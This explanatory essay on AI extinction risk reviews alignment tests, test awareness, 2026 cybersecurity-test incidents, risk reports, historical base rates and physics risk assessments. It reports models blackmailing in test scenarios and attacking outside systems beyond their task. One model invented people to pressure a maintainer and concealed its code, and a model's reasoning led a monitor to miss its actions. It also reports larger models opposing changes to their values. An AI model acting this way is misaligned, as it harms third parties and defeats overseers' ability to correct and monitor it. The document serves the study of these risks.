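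A model can say it wants to kill people without having that goal. A goal should persist across wordings and conversations, and affect what the model does when it can act. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta that the retrained models were "not coherent", since the same model gave a pleasant answer one moment and a malicious one the next. Even ordinary models can be inconsistent on serious matters. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice (2026)*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its high-stakes advice in 32% of comparisons when the same odds were presented as losses instead of gains.

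This instability is only partly reassuring. An AI agent with access to weapons could do lasting harm in one malicious run. But a plan to exterminate humanity would probably take many steps over a long period, and a system whose goals changed every few minutes would be unlikely to finish it.

### Test awareness

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well for that reason. This test awareness makes good results hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in every run of the replication, so its perfect score could reflect sound values, test awareness or both.

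Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real before it acted. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that tests can understate the danger, but it is not conclusive. The model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice, and something else about a run could have made the model more likely both to blackmail and to write that the scenario was real.

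Models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In the sabotage experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, but the difference is too small to mean much. A model that suspects a test might even misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake.

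Many models can tell tests from real use to some extent. In *EvalDetectBench (2026)*, 12 models judged material from 13 benchmarks, and all scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model can register the difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* found that the internal activity of six open models differed enough between test prompts and ordinary ones for a simple statistical classifier to score above 0.7 at telling them apart. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)* reported experiments on 37 open models and concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

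### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose someone has a 10% credence that future systems would be dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If a result is twice as likely when those systems would be dangerous as when they would be safe, then by Bayes' theorem the odds rise to 2 to 9, a credence of about 18%. A result that is equally likely in both cases leaves the credence at 10%, even if it is shocking.

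The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers found it. Suppose a team searching hard for a scenario in which a model behaves alarmingly would find one with 95% probability if future systems would be dangerous, and with 80% probability if they would be safe. Finding one would then raise a 10% credence that future systems would be dangerous to only about 12%. The same behaviour in ordinary use, without a search, would justify a much larger increase.

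Test awareness similarly weakens the evidence from good results. Suppose the credence that future systems would be dangerous is 10%, and a model then passes a safety test that it would pass 99% of the time if future systems would be safe. If they would be dangerous, the model might pass 30% of the time if it couldn't recognise the test, and 90% of the time if it could. A pass would lower the credence to about 3% in the first case, but only to about 9% in the second.

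Evaluators can also easily count the same evidence several times. Three independent results, each twice as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one, would raise a 10% credence in danger to 47%. But if blackmail, sabotage and hostile statements all arise because models imitate fictional AIs, they are closer to one result than to three, and the credence should be nearer the 18% that one result would support.

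None of these probabilities comes from an experiment. The arithmetic does not settle how informative a test is, but to do it, people who disagree about a result have to say how likely they thought it was in each case.

### Whether weak systems reveal anything about strong ones

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests on weak systems provide little evidence about how a system able to win a conflict with humanity would behave. As Bostrom warned, a weak AI may cooperate only while it has to. An AI strong enough to win would face a choice that no tested system had really faced, and if it chose badly, its developers would not get a second attempt. Greater ability can also change how an AI satisfies a preference. For example, an AI that wants admiration might replace people with simulated admirers.

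If weak systems reveal so little about a superintelligence, their failures are also poor evidence that it would kill everyone, and near-certainty about doom has to rest mainly on theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the failures still show that developers do not control what their training produces. Emergent misalignment supports that answer, since the researchers who discovered it did not expect their training to produce it.

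Others regard trends across model generations as the best available evidence. Developers build each generation largely with methods they tested on the last, so a trend shows whether those methods keep working as systems become more capable. Today's models already plan, use tools and reason about people who threaten their goals, so observing them provides better evidence than a thought experiment like the paperclip maximizer. On this view, the fall in Claude's blackmail rate from 96% to zero shows that developers can correct a dangerous tendency even as capability rises.

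Trends across newer and larger models are mixed. In *From 8B to Frontier*, the blackmail rate rose from 72% to 99% across successive DeepSeek models. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to having their values changed. In 2026, models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

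The falling blackmail rates are good evidence that developers can remove a failure once they have found it, but much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has found or that would appear only when an AI had a real chance of taking control. How much this limitation matters depends on how quickly AI capabilities increase. If they increase gradually, some systems will probably be strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to succeed, and their behaviour would be far more informative than any current test. Christiano thinks that automating AI research could make capabilities jump within months, in which case developers may never observe such a system.

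## Incidents with real systems and developers' risk reports

In the summer of 2026, investigators found that AI models had attacked real people and companies during cybersecurity tests. These cases are better evidence of what models do when a task gets difficult than Anthropic's experiment, in which the trapped executive was fictional. However, the models often wrote that everything around them was simulated.

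### What the models did

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving four Claude models and seven test runs. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a simulated network. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all scanners belonging to security companies, and the model went on to enter one company's live database.
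- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut down automatically. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

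The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more deceptive case on 28 July. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards to see how much the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

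One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Anthropic saw no concealment or coordination in its own four incidents, so AISI's case is worse in both respects. Mythos 5 also overstepped repeatedly, in nine of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

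### Mistake or excuse

In July, Anthropic had disclosed three of its incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation and regretted inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions.

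The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Investigators took each piece of information the model had received during the incident and showed it separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The investigators also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan. When they strengthened the signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs.

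Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. A more forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. Although the two models behaved similarly, they would need different remedies.

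Models do much of their training in simulations, and Anthropic considers it possible that they have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That may be a more innocent explanation for part of this behavior. But it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued when it acknowledged that the target might be real, or why it admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when investigators described their question as a private note that operators would not read.

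### What happened when the target was real

AISI (2026) published its own investigation in October, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted Mythos 5 from its progress notes, at the point just before it submitted the malicious code, and used another program to simulate the internet so that nobody could be harmed. They then edited the notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

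With about four edits, the model usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

This seems to contradict one of Anthropic's results. When Anthropic inserted one unambiguous line stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The position of the warning may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's next decision, while AISI's edits were in notes that the model then worked from for up to 50 turns. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing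 the model had read, but only 40% if it had come three turns earlier. If that is typical, a model can follow a rule at the start of a long job and stop following it within minutes.

Other models showed the same gap between words and actions as Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they replayed often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that the attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. This is a serious problem for learning an AI's intentions by questioning it, because the models' answers were correct but had little influence on their actions.

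The investigators call Mythos 5's behaviour motivated reasoning. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain these errors, since less capable Claude models made fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the errors probably came from the model's motivation to finish its task, but they had no access to details of its training and describe their evidence as indirect.

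### How common the behaviour is

The same team then built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a permitted target but could also attack an outsider. They measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and read its reasoning in the other runs to see why it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
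| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same attitude would attack more often, which may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.5.

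Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the responses it received were fabricated. The newer Claude models' improvement looked smaller in Anthropic's simulations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, though the program running those simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour.

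### What the incidents reveal about motives

None of this is evidence of a goal to harm humanity. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents pursued any goal beyond completing the exercise, and AISI also traced the deception in its case to the task. If anything, the incidents count slightly against the idea that Mythos 5 was hiding a hostile goal, because a model patiently hiding one would have had good reason to avoid a conspicuous attack on strangers that was likely to be investigated.

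These incidents are much better evidence of instrumental goals. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive a maintainer or to look for money online, but it did both because they seemed useful for retrieving a piece of data. Omohundro's imaginary chess-playing robot breaks into other machines for the same kind of reason.

The models bore nobody any ill will, but how reassuring that is depends on which route to extinction is most likely. Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from AIs that give human survival too little weight, so even proof that no AI would ever actively wish to kill people would remove only a small part of it. A model that treats a stranger as a means of finishing an exercise has a minor form of the same fault.

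These incidents differ from extinction as a side effect, however, which requires an AI with enormous power and a goal that never reaches a natural end. These models had a single exercise to complete, and the early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident from the moment its target disappeared and offered it a way to stop without penalty, the model abandoned the task every time. That supports Grace's view that AI systems need not pursue their goals without limit, and it suggests that giving today's models a way to stop would be an easy precaution. The result is less reassuring about future systems that companies train to work for months and to persist through setbacks.

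The incidents also bear on some of Carlsmith's premises more than others. They are fairly good evidence that developers struggle to build systems that stay within their limits, but they provide very little evidence about whether such failures would grow until humanity was disempowered, which is the question forecasters disagree about most. A volunteer maintainer was enough to stop the worst attack, but AISI warned that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

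### How a risk report reaches a verdict

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use before anyone knows what incidents it will cause, and some now publish their reasoning. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the blackmail experiment. It assesses the risk of sabotage, meaning that the model, while working inside an organisation, would tamper with systems or decisions in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely.

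The argument begins with threat pathways, the specific ways this could happen. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in the code used to build its successors, or copy itself beyond the company's control. Evidence about the model's goals comes next. Partly because of its alignment tests, Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent and dangerous goals. The blackmail result came from a contrived scenario and does not refute this.

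In the third step, Anthropic judged that Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without being caught. Because it did not consider these two general points sufficient, it also examined each pathway separately, including the monitoring and human checks that would hinder sabotage. It concluded that the remaining risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning.

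Invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that it could carry out serious sabotage if it did, and a 20% chance that monitors would then miss it:

5% × 10% × 20% = 0.1%

If the monitors would miss it 90% of the time, the result is 0.45%. One safeguard that is weaker than assumed can therefore make the risk estimate several times too low, even if the company has judged the model's goals correctly.

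The Mythos 5 incident exposed this kind of weakness. Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor in which another Claude model reads what an AI has done and flags anything suspicious. Anthropic had described this monitor in an August 2026 risk report and had designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. The same reasoning that led Mythos 5 to do harm would also have hidden the harm from the monitor, so the steps in the argument were not independent. Other safeguards would probably have worked, including the filters on Anthropic's public models, which would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic tested.

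The evidence about goals was also weak. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the practice a mistake.

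### A model that failed the test

Developers sometimes act on bad test results. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

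The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It reveals little about how dangerous the model was, because outsiders cannot tell from these reports how far the model fell short of the standard or how strict the standard was. AISI had found a similar problem in an earlier model of the same family. In a summary on its blog dated 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

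### How much weight the verdicts can bear

Companies decide what to investigate and what to publish, and have money at stake in both decisions. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing its mistake with Mythos 5 and for giving METR access to transcripts and staff. But its first explanation was the one that reflected best on its models, and its first search missed an incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe as the four. This suggests such behaviour is rare, though most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity.

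There are few cases, and they have less in common than the headlines suggested. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that none of the tests was being monitored. All of them also involved models assigned to attack computers. Anthropic saw models exceed the limits set for them in simulated work on ordinary software, but the incidents can't show how often that happens in everyday use.

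Even an honest risk report covers only one model, with the abilities and safeguards it has at the time. Much of the reassurance about Opus 4 came from what it couldn't do, and a superintelligence would by definition have few such limits. If the AI in the example above were certain to be able to carry out sabotage and evade every monitor, the risk would rise from 0.1% to 5%, the full probability that its goals are dangerous. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 were wrong about this part of the argument.

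## Historical base rates and earlier assessments of extinction risk

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases (a reference class), and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new case. An insurer pricing fire cover for a house, for example, first looks at how many nearby houses have burned. Extinction by AI has no obvious reference class, and according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies". Looser analogies exist, and both sides of the debate use them, usually without calculating a frequency from them.

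Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did the counting. The 2023 study collects dozens of past frequencies and works out what each would imply for superhuman AI. These are its figures for extinction within 50 years:

| Reference class | Lowest and highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
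| Serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat | almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Deaths from existing AI, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff used personal judgement to weight the classes, giving the most weight to the species class, the next most to the other extinction threats and far less to the remaining three. The weighted average is just under 4%, but the geometric mean is only about 0.03%. The study's estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one interprets the classes. Using only the species class gives a risk over a thousand times higher than using only the other extinction threats.

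### Species that met a more capable one

How a reference class is defined can affect the base rate as much as which class is chosen. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached them. If superhuman AI would affect humans as humans affected megafauna, the base rate is about 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives a rate of about 6%, and averaging over the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

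People who fear superintelligence will object to including gorillas in the average, because gorillas never outclassed other animals as humans did. That objection is reasonable if the worry is about an AI far beyond every human, and it favours the higher figures. But it relies on a theory about what intelligence does, and that theory does not come from the fossil record.

The megafauna extinctions also offer a rough parallel to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived abruptly, 62% to 80% of megafauna disappeared, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

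The species figures look too high because people will have at least some influence over what AI wants, whereas mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them. The figures may be too low if a superintelligence exceeds us by more than we exceeded mammoths. Some readers of the study suggested a closer comparison with the other human species that once lived alongside ours. In replies to comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff guessed that *Homo sapiens* may have wiped out one of about 18, the Neanderthals, which would be roughly 6%. Climate change probably killed most of the others, and some interbred with our ancestors instead of dying out. Freitas-Groff left out this comparison because the evidence was too unclear.

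The exercise narrows the debate a little. One can reach a risk of a few per cent without accepting a theory of instrumental goals, so it is hard to dismiss the danger as pure speculation. But only one reference class, human encounters with megafauna, yields a figure well above 50%. Freitas-Groff regards all these numbers as starting points and believes the risk is higher than they suggest.

### Technologies that did not end the world

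Sceptics prefer to compare AI with earlier inventions that frightened people. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron recalls that a committee of atomic scientists led by Einstein warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". An article in Reason adds failed environmental forecasts, including a prediction by the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000.

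Most of Miron's other examples count against the conclusion. Ken Olsen, who founded a computer company, saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, and the economist Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine. If they belong to any reference class, it is experts who underestimated a technology that then changed the world.

Freitas-Groff's figures for past inventions put the sceptics' argument in mathematical form. Suppose *n* inventions have looked capable of causing extinction and none has. With a standard statistical starting point for an unknown frequency, the estimated chance that the next one will do so is:

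P(extinction from the next invention) = 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*)

With no record, this gives 50%. With seven harmless inventions it gives 6.3%, and with 81 it gives 0.6%, the two ends of the range in the table. A sceptic who counted 500 could get 0.1%.

The base rate depends on which fears are counted. People who worried about early trains and electricity mostly feared for passengers and bystanders, not for the species. Well-informed people have seriously feared extinction from only a few technologies, and two of those, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, still pose that danger. So few cases prove little, since humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving nine inventions even if each had carried a 40% chance of extinction.

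Critics of the focus on extinction point out that the base rate of human extinction is zero. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* calls this observation "only mild comfort". The length of time humanity has survived is more informative than the fact that it has survived.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that length of time to limit the danger from all natural causes combined, including causes nobody has thought of. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

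P(survival for *t* years) = e^(−μ*t*)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction had been one in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting that long. At one in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat one in 87,000 as a likely upper limit on the annual risk and one in 14,000 as a nearly certain one. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the likely limit falls to one in 870,000.

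According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, disasters that kill 10% of the population have occurred about once every five centuries, and the frequency of a disaster is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it kills. Extending that pattern to 100% would imply an extinction about every 5,000 years. Our ancestors could not plausibly have survived that rate, so the pattern evidently does not extend to extinction.

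The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. For a technology that has existed for ten years, the same method and the same 10% standard show only that the annual risk is below about 21%. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so the method sets no limit on its risk. The risk analyst Seth Baum has cautioned that, even for natural hazards, the record leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Stone Age hunters could survive a volcanic winter without electricity or global trade because they had never depended on either.

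A new technology can easily pose a greater extinction risk than the upper limits estimated for natural causes. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in that year alone was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

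### Whether survivors can trust the record

The anthropic shadow complicates estimates of extinction risk based on the historical record, because only survivors can observe that record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that life's survival for nearly four billion years does not rule out catastrophes that sterilise the average region of space every 10,000 years. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that observers could not survive.

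Smaller disasters can leave a biased record too. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives the example of the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago. Only an impact within a narrow range of severity would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to humans, so humans were bound to find a crater of about that size.

One reply is to grant that selection occurs and estimate how much difference it makes. Suppose extinction typically comes within 1,000 years, while a species typically needs a million years to develop science. The few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and would have a history of about 1,000 years. Ours is at least 200 times longer, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled science as the result of one chance step, selection changed their limits on the extinction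 rate by less than a factor of two, however improbable they made the step.

The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then every species that asks the question will have a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible because advanced tools and art appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. The paper's limits on the extinction rate are also consistent with evidence that depends little on our own survival, such as the extinction rates of other mammals and the 1.7 million years that *Homo erectus* lasted.

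Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem in another way, by using the date the Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction had time to reach them. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated with 99.9% confidence that catastrophes able to sterilise a planet strike less than once in a billion years. They warn that the result does not cover man-made disasters in general.

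The most radical reply, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), is that there is no shadow to correct for, because beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, and whether they could have had different evidence does not matter in itself. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first. Under one, fatal eruptions never happen, and under the other, each of the last ten ages had a 50% chance of one. Under the second theory, the probability of surviving all ten was one in 1,024, so Bayes' theorem cuts the credence in it from 50% to about 0.1%. A believer in the shadow leaves the credence at 50%, because anyone able to consider the question must have survived, whichever theory is true. Thomas answers that this ignores the evidence that anyone is here to consider it.

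Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns almost nothing from their long lives, because they were chosen for being old. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, the result would be impressive. Thomas thinks humanity's position is more like the second study. Many philosophers hesitate to count their own existence as evidence, because doing so can favour any theory that predicts more observers. Thomas replies that the argument needs no special assumption about the number of observers, and that estimating the rate of eruptions is no different from estimating the bias of a coin.

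Thomas seems right that humanity's survival so far is some evidence about extinction risk. But it is stronger evidence about asteroids than about AI, because our ancestors never faced a superintelligence.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have twice investigated whether one of their own experiments might kill everyone. The first case began in 1942, when Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, fusion would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, soon calculated that this would not happen.

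Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than was likely, yet losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, by a small factor in the worst case. The true margin was presumably much wider, but they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

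In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The story has often been repeated, but the 1946 report contains no such probability. When the scientist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable.

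Bethe was right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but bomb physicists later made a serious mistake. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the test as a model that failed even though its makers understood the underlying theory and knew the stakes. An error of two to four times would matter in a calculation with a safety margin of two, but not in one with a margin of a million.

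### Particle colliders

The second case is particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, critics feared three disasters. A collision might shift space into a lower energy state, destroying everything in a bubble that expands at the speed of light. It might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Or it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that converts ordinary matter into more strangelets.

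The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. The comparison is imperfect because debris from a cosmic ray usually flies off at great speed, whereas a collider could leave a dangerous particle almost at rest. A safety analysis published in 1999 therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would eventually enter new stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how often such collisions can produce strangelets. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

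That argument needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times greater than the risk the argument was supposed to establish. The argument did have a gap, because it treated the survival of the Earth and visible stars as straightforward evidence of safety. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers could not have seen anything else. They repaired the argument by combining the limit of one cosmic catastrophe per billion years with an estimate that natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by at least 1,000 to one. This gave a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

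The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would not destroy the Earth. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays long ago and survived. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

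Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability that the LHC would cause a catastrophe, but Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper argues that such a number means little, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. The LHC has since run for years without harm, which is evidence against a large risk but cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 10⁴⁰.

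Both investigations could draw on settled physics. Scientists had measured how radiation carries away heat and how often cosmic rays arrive, and they could set the unknown quantities to their worst plausible values and check whether the result was still safe. A similar assessment of AI has much less to start from, because nobody can calculate what goals a trained AI will have, and there is no natural record of superintelligences comparable to the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions whose results astronomers can observe.

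### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues add the possibility that it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. Then:

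(0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.0001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000001

The estimated risk is then about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report's argument. Checking that argument, or finding a second one that does not depend on it, could change the estimate a lot, while a more precise calculation would hardly change it. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

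A 1% chance that an argument is flawed is not unusually pessimistic. Researchers have estimated from retraction rates that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. An argument can also fail because the theory behind it is incomplete. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was too low by a factor of more than 100, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat.

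The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, assuming society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. But a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the RHIC analysis, the collider turned out to be as harmless as before. If the risk given a flaw is one in a billion, the total risk stays at one in a billion.

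Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities don't cancel as neatly for AI, because there are proposed mechanisms by which it could end the world and no plausible ones for a pencil.

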